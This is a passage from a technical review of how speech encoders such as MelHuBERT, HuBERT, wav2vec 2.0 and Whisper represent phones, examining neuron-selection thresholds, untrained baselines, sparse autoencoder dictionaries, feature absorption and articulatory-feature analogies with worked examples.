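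Then they move from phones to classes. They divided 39 English phones into 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants. A neuron is a candidate for class $i$ if it belongs to the sets of at least 80% of the phones in the class, which means 12 of the 15 vowels, for example. Writing $N_i$ for the candidates, the group neurons of the class are those that are candidates for no other class, and the property neurons are all the group neurons together:

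$$G_i = N_i \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq i} N_j, \qquad P = \bigcup_i G_i$$

An invented block of ten neurons shows what these rules keep and discard. Two neurons are active on each frame, so the chance level is 20%, which is also the threshold for a phone's set. Each number is the percentage of a phone's frames on which a neuron is active, so every column adds up to 200.

| Neuron | [m] | [n] | [i] | [a] |
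|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 7 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The set for [m] is {1, 2, 7}, for [n] {1, 3, 7}, for [i] {4, 5, 7, 8} and for [a] {4, 6, 7}. Suppose the classes are nasals and vowels. With two phones per class, the 80% rule requires a neuron to be in both sets, so the candidates are 1 and 7 for the nasals and 4 and 7 for the vowels. Neuron 7 is excluded because it is a candidate for both classes, which leaves neuron 1 as the property neuron for nasals and neuron 4 for vowels.

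Lin and colleagues also treated each phone as its own class. In the example, this gives neuron 2 for [m], 3 for [n], 5 and 8 for [i], and 6 for [a]. None of these was a property neuron before, and neurons 1 and 4 are no longer included. "Phone neurons" can thus refer to two sets with no neurons in common, depending on the grouping.

The rules also affect which articulatory features the method can find. Neuron 7 responds to all four sounds, which are all voiced, so it could be a voicing detector. In the real analysis, a neuron that responded to every voiced sound would be a candidate for both the vowels and the voiced consonants, and the method would discard it. The method would also miss a nasal detector, because only 3 of the 15 voiced consonants are nasals and a neuron must respond to 12 of the 15 to be a candidate. The method can show that neurons distinguish vowels from consonants, but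 a short list of property neurons is not evidence that an encoder lacks units for voicing or nasality.

### Vowels, consonants and speakers

The activation patterns contain finer detail. Lin and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to map the phones so that those with similar patterns lay close together. Vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants formed separate clusters. Within these clusters, the nasals lay together, as did the diphthongs, which are vowels that change as the speaker says them, such as the one in *time*. The semi-vowels [r], [y], [w] and [l] lay between the vowels and the other consonants, although the team had classed them as voiced consonants. Neurons that respond to several nasals but not to other consonants would place the nasals together in this way.

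To compare blocks and models, they used the silhouette score. For one point on the map, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own class and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other class. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

which approaches 1 when the classes are compact and far apart, and is negative when a point is closer to another class than to its own. A high score doesn't always mean that the clusters are phonetically sensible. In Krug and Stober's recogniser, the score for phonemes was highest in layer 9, where the algorithm had found large clusters that did not separate the phonemic categories. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring classes that they had fixed in advance.

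In MelHuBERT, all twelve blocks separated the three classes well, and the eighth separated them best. The team also recomputed the patterns separately for male and female speakers, and for three pitch ranges with boundaries at about 129 and 180 Hz. These patterns formed tight clusters in the first two blocks and the last one, but loose clusters in the blocks between.

Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis on HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, using the best block of each model. Phones clustered in all three. wav2vec 2.0 scored much lower than the others for gender and pitch, perhaps because its distractors come from the same speaker as the target, though they do not test this explanation. Fine-tuning MelHuBERT to identify speakers made its gender and pitch clusters much tighter, but fine-tuning it to recognise phones did not noticeably improve its phone clusters. At least by this measure,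 pretraining had apparently already separated phone classes about as much as training on phone labels could.

The number of property neurons per block largely followed the scores, with few gender and pitch neurons in the middle blocks. The early blocks had considerably more property neurons than the last one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the information is harder to access in early blocks, so representing it takes more neurons.

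In the first block, the lists of gender and pitch neurons overlapped more than other pairs of lists, and the other blocks looked similar. This is unsurprising, since men's voices are on average lower than women's. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, found the same link with a different method. For a range of self-supervised models, they averaged each recording's features into one vector and found that the direction in which these averages varied most followed pitch and associated characteristics such as gender.

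The division into vowels and consonants also appears without forced-alignment labels, though the boundaries are less clean than in the phone table. In *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used k-means to sort vectors from MelHuBERT's ninth block into three clusters. One cluster contained mostly vowels, another a mixture of vowels and voiced consonants, and the third mainly consonants, both voiced and unvoiced.

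### The need for an untrained network

Training might explain less of the clustering than it appears to, because phones in the same class already sound alike. Even a network with random weights will give them similar patterns if it responds similarly to similar inputs.

This effect could be strong in the ranking method. Suppose a feedforward layer has random weights, and the input vectors of two frames have a cosine of 0.9, so they point in nearly the same direction. A neuron's inputs on the two frames are then correlated at 0.9, and a neuron in the top 1% on one frame has about a 54% chance of being in the top 1% on the other. That chance is about 13% at a cosine of 0.5 and 1% for unrelated frames. Two frames of [m] will therefore tend to share many active neurons even in an untrained network, and a frame of [m] will share more with a frame of [n] than with a frame of [s].

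Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, measured this effect in three networks. One was a transformer recogniser with 12 encoder layers. The others were recurrent networks, which process a recording step by step and carry information forward from each step to the next. One of those recognised speech and the other matched spoken captions to images. For each network, the team trained a linear classifier, or probe, to name the phoneme from a single time step, then did the same with an untrained copy. They scored the probes by how far they reduced the error of always guessing the most common phoneme:

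$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{E_{\text{guess}} - E_{\text{probe}}}{E_{\text{guess}}}$$

The untrained recurrent networks scored almost as well as the trained ones. Chrupała and colleagues write that, from this test alone, they would have concluded that learning has only a weak effect on how such networks encode phonology. A random recurrent layer mixes each frame with the ones before it, and this seems to help the probe. The untrained transformer did much worse than the trained one, and its scores did not improve with depth. With random weights, attention blends every time step with all the others, which blurs the local detail.

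This is fairly good news for research on Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which are all transformers. But most scores for untrained networks were well above zero, and Chrupała and colleagues recommend always reporting them as a baseline. They note that earlier studies of phonemes in neural networks, including those by Nagamine and colleagues and by Krug, Knaebel and Stober, had not reported this baseline. Krug and Stober's later study and both studies of property neurons also lack it.

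Some studies have weaker substitutes. Räsänen and colleagues compared their layers with the raw spectrogram and with networks trained, without labels, to model or reconstruct their input. Those networks separated phones little or no better than the spectrogram did. In *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques*, Pellegrini and Mouysset (2016) sorted 100 examples of each of 33 French phones into 33 clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the phones, from 0 to 1. The raw input scored between 0.3 and 0.4. With their best method, the first convolution layer of a phoneme recogniser scored 0.34 and the last hidden layer 0.74. Yet on a map of the first layer, voiced and voiceless stops formed neat groups, as did voiced and voiceless fricatives. Such groups can evidently appear where training has added little to the input.

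MelHuBERT separated phone classes best in its eighth block, which suggests that the separation doesn't come only from the sound of the input. If it did, the first block should separate the classes about as well as any other, because the later blocks of an untrained transformer add nothing. Training probably accounts for the improvement from the first block to the eighth, but it may account for less of the good separation already present in the first block. Applying the same thresholds to a MelHuBERT with random weights would show how much of the separation comes from training, and would take little compute.

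*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) extends the comparison to the whole of training. The researchers trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on 960 hours of speech and used probes to track when phonemes become decodable and in which layers. Their main probe had a hidden layer, so they also ran a linear probe to check that the results did not depend on what the main probe itself could learn. Because the probes read whole layers, they cannot show when individual neurons become selective.

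### How many neurons a phone needs

Lin and colleagues do not give a single number of neurons per phone, and any number their method produced would depend on its thresholds. The rule for counting a neuron as active sets the number of active neurons at about 31 per frame. The size of a phone's set depends on how often a neuron must be active to qualify.

There is an upper limit. Let $\rho$ be the share of a phone's frames on which a neuron has to be active. If 31 neurons are active on each frame, the shares $p_j(k)$ of all the neurons add up to 31. Each member of the set accounts for more than $\rho$ of this total, so

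$$|S_k| < \frac{31}{\rho}$$

The table gives the largest possible set for a block of 3,072 neurons.

| Neurons active per frame | $\rho$ = 1% | $\rho$ = 10% | $\rho$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (top 1%) | no useful limit | 309 | 61 |
| 154 (top 5%) | no useful limit | 1,539 | 307 |

Lin and colleagues used the top left cell. Their follow-up with Cheng gives the two thresholds separate names but also sets both to 1%. At that level, a neuron active on 2% of [m] frames counts as much as one active on 90% of them. A neuron with no preference can also be counted by chance, because its true share is 1% and random variation will put it above the threshold for about half of the phones. The 80% rule removes most of these neurons, but if all 3,072 were like this and the phones varied independently, 50 to 60 would still qualify as candidates for each class.

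Raising $\rho$ always shrinks the sets, but it can increase or decrease the number of property neurons. In the ten-neuron example, with each phone as its own class, there are four property neurons at a threshold of 5%, five at 20% and three at 50%. At 5%, neuron 8 is not counted because it belongs to both [m] and [i]. At 20%, it is counted because it belongs only to [i]. At 50%, it belongs to neither, and neuron 5 is no longer counted either.

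The number of classes matters just as much. Lin, Cheng and colleagues report that the method finds fewer neurons as the number of classes grows, which they call an inherent drawback. With 39 classes, a neuron can be disqualified by its activity on any of the other 38. One that was active on 60% of [m] frames and 1.1% of [n] frames would not count as an [m] neuron. They looked at this most closely for neurons that distinguish groups of speakers, which had to respond across every phonetic cluster. With 39 or 100 clusters instead of three, few of these neurons remained outside the first and last blocks.

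Lin and colleagues kept only the property neurons for phones, gender and pitch in a pruning test, which left about a fifth of MelHuBERT's neurons, or some 600 per block. The follow-up used three phonetic clusters and two speaker clusters, and selected an average of 867 neurons per block in MelHuBERT and 780 in wav2vec 2.0. These totals include neurons for speakers and cover all phones at once. Dividing them by 39 would not give the number of neurons that respond to each phone, because most phones share their neurons with others in the same class.

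In principle, six units that are either on or off are enough to identify any of 39 phones, since six units have 64 combinations and five have only 32. An encoder could therefore distinguish all the phones with six perfect detectors for the right articulatory features, instead of the 39 it would need with one detector per phone.

Aparin and colleagues tested real units in 2026 on recordings of five people saying the names of English letters. They ranked the coordinates of HuBERT's output by how well each separated one vowel letter from the others, then gave a classifier the best one, the best two, and so on. One or two coordinates were enough for high accuracy, as were one or two dictionary units. The result for coordinates is striking because they came from a block's output rather than from feedforward neurons.

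The task was easy, though, because the speakers said each letter on its own and the same five people appear in the training and test recordings. A coordinate that separates the name of *A* from those of *E* and *O* for these five people might do much worse when a new speaker says the same vowel in the middle of a sentence, next to a nasal.

Phones are harder to identify in running speech, even with every coordinate available. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), a linear probe that read all the coordinates of a wav2vec 2.0 layer identified the phoneme correctly at most 85% of the time, in the ninth transformer block, and 51% of the time from the output of the convolutions, before any transformer block. The most direct way to find the smallest sufficient set of neurons for a phone would be to add feedforward neurons one at a time until the accuracy for that phone stopped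 rising, but none of these studies did this on running speech.

That number would still differ from the number of neurons that carry information about the phone. In the experiment with spoken letters, one or two dictionary units were enough to recognise a vowel, but Aparin and colleagues had to delete 1,152 of the 6,144 units before a classifier using the remaining ones could hardly recognise *A*.

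## Sparse dictionaries trained on encoder activations

An encoder's architecture fixes the axes of its neurons, but a sparse autoencoder can use any direction that helps reconstruct the activations. It therefore also works on the residual stream, where single coordinates of Whisper tiny had no recognisable sounds among their top examples. Researchers have trained these dictionaries since 2023, first on Whisper and later on HuBERT and WavLM, and many of the units correspond to speech sounds. It is less clear how much of this correspondence comes from the encoder and how much from the way the dictionaries are trained.

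### From 200 entries to 36,000

Reid trained the earliest dictionaries on the residual stream after the last two blocks of Whisper tiny's encoder, and listened to the audio clips that most strongly activated each unit. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* presents six of these units. Three from the last block respond to "r", "n" and "p". Three from the block before it respond to "l", to the vowel of *time*, and to "an/in/on".

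That last label may describe one sound in context rather than three sequences. English speakers usually lower the velum before an [n], so the vowels in all three are partly nasal. A unit for nasal vowels, or for [n] at the end of a syllable, would have the same top examples. Reid chose the six as illustrations and does not say how many units were less clear, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with the 37 of 50 neurons that had speech labels.

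Sadov repeated the experiment with dictionaries of very different sizes. Based on the highest unit numbers he cites, two of the dictionaries have at least 5,156 and 36,619 entries.

| Model and training | Entries | Units for speech sounds | Other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny, L1 | 200 | m, ch/sh, th, i | boundaries between words |
| Whisper tiny, top-k | over 5,000 | w, m, r, p/b, a | microphone or mouth noise |
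| Whisper large-v3, L1 | over 36,000 | s, t/d, I, "you" | silence before speech, start of speech, pauses where a comma would go |

In the smallest dictionary, units tended to respond to several similar sounds, which fits Sadov's suspicion that 200 entries were too few. The larger dictionaries have separate units for [m], [r] and [s], but they also have one unit for "p/b" and another for "t/d". A shortage of entries is unlikely to explain "t/d", because the dictionary for large-v3 has more than 28 entries for each of the layer's 1,280 coordinates.

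The sounds in each merged pair differ only in voicing. "P/b" covers the stops made with the lips and "t/d" those made at the alveolar ridge, so each unit could represent a combination of place and manner. The merging could also have an acoustic explanation. Many English speakers hardly vibrate their vocal folds during the [b] of *bay*, and listeners tell it from [p] mainly by the missing puff of breath. After [s], as in *spin*, [p] lacks the puff too. A unit that responded to the sound of the closure and release would respond to both stops even if nothing in the encoder corresponded to "labial". Listening to examples, as Sadov did, can't show which explanation is right.

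His lists also leave out most of the units. Many entries in the top-k dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active, despite an extra loss term intended to prevent this. Some clear units in a speech encoder don't concern sound. When he multiplied the activation of the comma unit by 100, Whisper filled the transcript with commas.

### Affricates in a fine-tuned HuBERT

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, used phone labels from TIMIT instead of listening. The model was HuBERT LARGE, fine-tuned to transcribe LibriSpeech. The dictionary describes the output of the last block's feedforward network, a vector of 1,024 numbers per frame. Parra trained the dictionary on 762,438 frames with an L1 penalty. About 3% of its 4,096 entries, or some 120, are active on a typical frame.

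For the ten units whose activations varied most, Parra plotted the frames on which each unit exceeded its own 99th percentile. The plots show short, separate bursts, which Parra compares to the spikes of nerve cells. Some of this pattern comes from the plotting rule, because every unit exceeds its 99th percentile on 1% of frames however it behaves, and those frames tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames of speech are similar.

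The averages for each class of sounds are more informative. Four high-variance units responded more to affricates, the sounds at the start of *chip* and *jump*, than to other classes. Some had higher averages for stops than for vowels. Three others were active for every class, and Parra calls them polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. But a unit that responded only to loudness or to a speaker's voice would also be active for every class.

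Averaging activations over phone classes makes a unit for a single phone easier to notice if its class is small. Suppose a unit activates at 1 on one phone and 0 on all others, and the phones within each class are equally common. Its class average is 0.5 if the phone is one of the two English affricates, 0.11 if it is one of nine fricatives, and 0.07 if it is one of 15 vowels. A unit for [tʃ] alone would therefore look like an affricate unit, while a unit for a single vowel might not appear to be tied to any class. Each of Parra's four units could be responding to one affricate or to both.

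The choice of units also matters, because ranking by variance favours units that respond to broad classes. A unit that is active with strength $a$ on a share $p$ of the frames has a variance of $a^2 p(1-p)$. For a strength of 1, that is 0.25 if the unit is active on half of the frames and 0.02 if it is active on 2% of them. Units for rare phones can therefore rank near the top only if their activations are unusually large. Parra's result is good evidence that the dictionary contains some selective units, but it doesn't show what the other 4,000 or so respond to.

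### Dictionaries for every layer

Aparin and colleagues trained a separate dictionary on each of the twelve encoder layers in both Whisper small and HuBERT BASE. Each dictionary had 6,144 entries and was trained on about 2,800 hours of audio, in 200,000 batches of 50 seconds. Dictionaries four times as large reconstructed the activations about as accurately.

Only about 40% of the training frames contained speech, while 45% contained music and 15% other sounds. Many units therefore have nothing to do with phones. When the team sorted units by domain, it classed no more than about 3.5% of Whisper's units as specialised for speech at the level of single frames. This figure is not an estimate of the number of phone units, because a unit counted as specialised only if it was active at least 4 percentage points more often in speech than in music and other sounds. Most phone units would fail this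 test because their phones are too rare. If [m] takes up 2% of speech, for example, a unit that is active on every [m] and nothing else is active on only 2% of speech frames, so it cannot qualify.

To find phone units directly, Aparin and colleagues aligned 1,000 recordings from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook speech, with their transcripts. Write $z_j(t)$ for the activation of unit $j$ on frame $t$, $y_t$ for the phoneme label of that frame, and $\theta$ for the activation above which a unit counts as active. Unit $j$ gets the label $k$ if $k$ accounts for more than half of its active frames:

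$$\frac{\#\{t : z_j(t) > \theta,\; y_t = k\}}{\#\{t : z_j(t) > \theta\}} > \frac{1}{2}$$

The rule measures how pure a unit's responses are, but not how many instances of the phoneme the unit misses. A unit that responded to one [m] in a hundred and to nothing else would get the label [m]. Some units may well behave this way. In a separate experiment with recordings of brain activity, many of the units examined were active mostly on one vowel, but not on every instance of it.

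The labeling procedure can find phone units but not articulatory ones. It gives a unit a phoneme label only if that phoneme accounts for more than half of the unit's active frames, so no unit can get two labels. A unit equally active on [m] and [n] would get no label, and neither would a unit for voicing. A "p/b" unit with 55% of its active frames on [p] would be labeled a [p] unit.

### What an accuracy of 0.92 means

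The team then tested the labels on 1,000 recordings from LibriTTS, using only the last layer (the twelfth). A frame counted as correct if at least one active unit had the right label. By this measure, accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

This test is lenient because an average of 50 units are active per frame. In the invented example below, each frame's labels are listed from strongest to weakest activation.

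| True phone | Labels of the active units | Any unit correct | Strongest unit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| [b] | p, b, d | yes | no |
| [ae] | eh, ae | yes | no |
| [t] | t, d, k, s | yes | yes |
| [m] | n, m | yes | no |
| [s] | s, z | yes | yes |

Accuracy is 100% under the team's lenient rule but 40% if the strongest unit has to be right. A recogniser has to choose one phone, and the lenient score is not evidence that these units would let it do so.

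A little probability shows how far the rule can raise a score. Suppose $n$ labelled units are active on a frame, each has the right label with probability $q$, and they make their mistakes independently. Then the chance that the frame counts as correct is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For units that barely pass the labelling rule, $q$ is about 0.5. If their mistakes were independent, one such unit per frame would give an accuracy of 50%, two would give 75%, three 88% and four 94%, so four would be enough to exceed Whisper's 0.92. In practice it would take more than four, because units that confuse [b] with [p] will often do so on the same frames. But 50 units are available, and Aparin and colleagues do not report how many of them have labels.

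The threshold $\theta$ affects the result too. A lower one makes more units count as active on each frame, which gives each frame more chances to be correct, although it may also cost some units their labels. Neither the main text nor the appendix of the paper gives the value for this test. A threshold of 0.1 does appear, but in a different experiment, where a captioning program described the sounds that activated each unit. (That program was of little use for phones. It described a unit that responded to "ba" as a man speaking.)

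The scores are best read as coverage, meaning that on about nine frames in ten, at least one active unit prefers the right phoneme. They are not comparable with the 85% that a linear probe reached on wav2vec 2.0, because the probe had to name a single phoneme for each frame.

The scores lack a baseline even as a measure of coverage. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries on synthetic data with known features. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On activations from real models, dictionaries with random directions or random activation patterns did nearly as well as fully trained ones on tests of interpretability and probing.

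The same could happen with phonemes, because a random direction, like a neuron in an untrained network, tends to respond similarly to similar frames. With 6,144 random directions and the lenient rule, the accuracy might be fairly high. Labelling random directions and HuBERT's 768 coordinates in the same way would show how much the trained dictionary adds.

### Whether a second dictionary finds the same units

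Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. If an [m] unit reflects the encoder rather than an accident of training, it should appear again. Aparin and colleagues compared two dictionaries that they had trained on the same HuBERT activations from different random seeds. Let $A$ be the set of frames on which a unit from one dictionary is active, and $B$ the same for a unit from the other. The two units match if

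$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} > 0.5$$

For two units that are active equally often, this means they share more than two thirds of their frames. The table shows how many of the 6,144 units had a match on LibriSpeech recordings. The second row compares dictionaries for HuBERT with those for Whisper.

| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two seeds | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
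| HuBERT and Whisper | 50 (0.8%) | 95 (1.5%) | 65 (1.1%) | 125 (2.0%) | 180 (2.9%) |

According to the paper's abstract, over 50% of units are consistent, but only layers 10 and 12 of the five in the table reach that share. In the first layer, more than 90% of units have no counterpart. Some unmatched units may be dead, or may respond to music but never to speech, so the share of consistent units is probably higher among those that respond to speech. Still, someone who finds an interesting unit in an early layer of HuBERT should train a second dictionary before drawing conclusions from it.

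For Whisper, the paper compares the finished dictionaries only with their own versions from halfway through training. At layer 12, 4,650 units had a match. But the two versions share a starting point, which makes them more alike than dictionaries from separate runs. For HuBERT's last layer, the same comparison found 4,340 matches, while comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds found 3,164. How stable Whisper's units are across seeds remains unknown.

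Fewer than 3% of HuBERT's units match one of Whisper's at any layer. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and objectives. The two encoders may still share phone units, because the matching rule is strict about timing. For example, an [m] of 60 milliseconds lasts three frames. If HuBERT's [m] unit is active on frames 1 to 3 and Whisper's on frames 2 to 4, they share two frames out of four. That ratio of 0.5 is too low to count as a match, even if both units respond to every [m] and to nothing else. Matching units by their phoneme labels would be a fairer way to test whether the encoders share phone units.

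### Why sparsity favours phones over articulatory features

Sparse training can produce phone units even if the encoder builds every phone from articulatory features. Finding reliable units for [m], [s] and [r] in these dictionaries would therefore not show that the encoder represents whole phones.

Take the six consonants [p], [b], [t], [d], [m] and [n], and an imaginary encoder that represents them by adding up directions for voicing, nasality and labial place:

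$$x = c + s_V\,d_V + s_N\,d_N + s_L\,d_L$$

Here $c$ is a constant, each $s$ is 1 if the phone has the corresponding feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the three directions $d$ are perpendicular unit vectors. This encoder has a direction for each feature and represents phones only as combinations of features. [t] has none of the three features, so its vector is $c$, which the autoencoder can store in its constant term.

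One dictionary has an entry for each of the three features. Another has an entry for each phone, pointing along the sum of that phone's feature directions, such as $d_V + d_N + d_L$ for [m]. Both dictionaries reconstruct all six vectors perfectly. The table shows how many entries each needs, and the L1 penalty if every entry's direction has length 1.

| Phone | Features present | Articulatory entries active | Penalty | Phone entries active | Penalty |
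|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | labial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [b] | voice, labial | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| [t] | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [d] | voice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [m] | voice, nasal, labial | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| [n] | voice, nasal | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

The penalty for a phone entry is the length of the phone's total, which is the square root of 3 for [m]. If the phones are equally common, the average penalty is 1.5 for the articulatory dictionary and 1.09 for the phone dictionary. Training an L1 autoencoder with room for all the phones would therefore favor the phone dictionary, although the articulatory one describes how this encoder works.

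A top-k autoencoder has the same preference when $k$ is small. With one active entry per frame, the articulatory dictionary can't rebuild [m], because it would have to leave out two of the three directions. With three active entries, both dictionaries give perfect reconstructions and the preference disappears. In practice, the preference can remain even with a limit of 50 entries per frame, because those entries also have to describe everything else about the frame. Using one entry for [m] instead of three leaves two more to reduce the error elsewhere.

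A shortage of entries instead favors articulatory units. Three articulatory entries are enough for all six consonants, while the phone dictionary requires five, so an autoencoder with room for only three entries would do best with the articulatory ones. In a dictionary of 6,144 entries, one entry for each English phone would take up less than 1% of the total. Phone units are therefore likely in large dictionaries, and units for broader classes are likely in small ones, which fits the "ch/sh" unit among Sadov's 200.

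Sadov's "p/b" and "t/d" units fit less well, since they come from large dictionaries. Perhaps [p] and [b] differ so little in Whisper's activations that a separate entry for each would barely improve the reconstruction. Or the dictionary might represent [b] with two entries, one for labial stops and another for voicing. In that case, a voicing unit should be active on [b] frames, together with "p/b", but not on [p] frames. His short lists include no such unit, but he inspected only a few of the thousands of units.

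Phone units are therefore weak evidence about how the encoder represents phones, since training the dictionary would tend to produce them whether the encoder stored phones whole or built them from articulatory features. Units for articulatory classes in a large dictionary are stronger evidence, because they appear even though training favours phone units.

### A voicing unit that is silent on [m]

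Real dictionaries can mix phone units with articulatory ones, which creates another problem that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named feature absorption. It happens when one property implies another. Every [m] is voiced, so a dictionary with a unit for voicing and a unit for [m] would ideally activate both on each [m]. But it can use one fewer active unit by adding the voicing direction to the [m] unit and leaving the voicing unit inactive on [m].

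| Phone | Voicing unit, ideal | [m] unit, ideal | Voicing unit, absorbed | [m] unit, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [b] | active | silent | active | silent |
| [d] | active | silent | active | silent |
| [n] | active | silent | active | silent |
| [m] | active | active | silent | active |

The encoder and the reconstruction of [m] are the same in both cases, because the [m] unit that absorbed voicing now contributes the voicing direction as well as its own. But the voicing unit now responds to [b], [d] and [n] and misses [m], and those three phones are not a natural class. If the four phones were equally common, the unit would detect 75% of voiced frames. If [z], [n] and the vowels had their own units too, each could absorb voicing in the same way, and the voicing unit might respond to hardly anything.

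Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption in a small simulation. They created four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four entries and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second feature occurred only with the first. The unit for the first feature stopped activating whenever the second feature was present, and the second unit's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

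Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. One dictionary unit was active on words that start with *s* and seemed to be a good detector for them, but it was silent on the word *short*. Another unit, specific to that word, was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with *s*" direction as the main unit's was, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much to that direction. When they removed the "starts with *s*" component from the unit's direction, the unit no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter. Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't solve it.

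Sadov lists absorption among the limitations of sparse autoencoders, but he did not measure it, and neither did Parra or Aparin and colleagues. It seems likely in speech, since every phone implies several articulatory features. It could also explain why vowel units miss some instances of their vowel, if units for particular words or syllables respond instead. These gaps could also reflect a more harmless effect called feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one property among several units, as large dictionaries often do. Chanin and colleagues found one unit for words beginning with a capital *L* and another for words beginning with a lower-case *l*. A dictionary could divide a vowel in the same way, for example into one unit for stressed syllables and one for unstressed syllables, which together would cover every instance.

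### Dictionaries from 2026 and the missing articulatory test

Results from several newer dictionaries don't settle whether units are phonetic or articulatory. In *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained top-k dictionaries on WavLM LARGE and on SPEAR, another self-supervised speech encoder. The dictionaries have 5,120 entries, of which 256 are active on each frame. A phone recogniser given WavLM's original vectors had a phone error rate of 6.08% on LibriSpeech, compared with 6.84% for one given only the dictionary activations. On podcasts, the rates were 28.8% and 30.9%. A sparse code can therefore keep nearly all the phone information a recogniser needs, provided the recogniser can use all the units together.

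Guta and colleagues wanted to separate phone information from the speaker's voice, and report that sparsity alone did not do this. They therefore trained the dictionary to divide its units into two groups, one for recognising phones and one for tasks such as identifying the speaker. At first, the speaker group still held a lot of phone information. On SPEAR, a recogniser that read only the speaker group had a phone error rate of 12.4%, compared with 4.8% for the phone group. In another version, which allowed the speaker group only 16 active units per frame, that group's error rate was 66.6%, so the leakage depends a good deal on how many units a group can use. When the training also penalised phone information in the speaker group and speaker information in the phone group, the first version's error rate rose to 80.3% for the speaker group, but recognition from the phone group also got worse,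 with an error rate of 8.9%.

In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained dictionaries on seven audio encoders. In CLAP-HTSAT, a model that matches audio with written descriptions, about eight units on average held the evidence for a label. In speech encoders, the evidence was spread over larger and more polysemantic sets of units, which would be consistent with phone information being spread over many units. Their tests cover sound events, music and emotion as well as speech, so the result may not carry over to phones. They also found that distorting the audio deactivated many of the Whisper units that a classifier relied on, even though the encoder's overall output stayed similar. Phone units found in clean audiobooks may likewise stop responding in noisy recordings.

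Phoneme units also appear in models that produce speech. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes units for phonemes, laughter, breaths and accents, and a few that respond to the same word or phoneme-like event in both text and speech. The descriptions appear much less reliable for units that respond to audio than for those that respond to text. When used to predict which new examples would activate a unit, they scored 0.65 for audio units and 0.92 for text units, where 0.5 is chance.

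As of December 2026, no one appears to have scored the units of a speech dictionary against a table of articulatory features such as PanPhon's. The closest work is *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026), which compares WavLM's activations with PanPhon's features, but it uses directions computed from the averages of labelled phones instead of a dictionary.

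The rule that Aparin and colleagues applied to phonemes would not be enough to score a dictionary for articulatory features. An [m] unit is active only on frames that are voiced, nasal and labial, so a rule based on purity would label it a detector for all three. A voicing unit would also have to respond to most voiced sounds, but this requirement would exclude units that have lost some of their sounds to absorption.

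One way around the problem is to compare the directions of the units. If the encoder adds up articulatory features, as in the six-consonant example, the phone units have the same structure. Once their directions are scaled to the size of the vectors they rebuild, the direction for [b] minus the direction for [p] leaves only voicing, and so does [d] minus [t]. If the encoder stores each phone separately, there is no reason to expect the two differences to agree. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, looked for this kind of agreement in the average vectors of labelled phones, which requires no dictionary.

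## Adding and subtracting articulatory features

Choi and colleagues adapted a well-known test for word vectors, in which the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lands near the vector for *queen*. Writing $r_k$ for the encoder's vector for phone $k$, the corresponding prediction for voicing is

$$r_{[b]} \approx r_{[p]} + (r_{[d]} - r_{[t]})$$

The same sum can also start from [d], as $r_{[d]} + (r_{[p]} - r_{[t]})$. The difference in parentheses is then a change of place from the alveolar ridge to the lips, so one set of four phones tests two contrasts.

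### Building the analogies from PanPhon

The team did not choose the sets of phones by hand. Writing $h_k$ for the PanPhon values of phone $k$, they searched TIMIT's phones for every set of four in which the first differs from the second exactly as the third differs from the fourth:

$$h_1 - h_2 = h_3 - h_4$$

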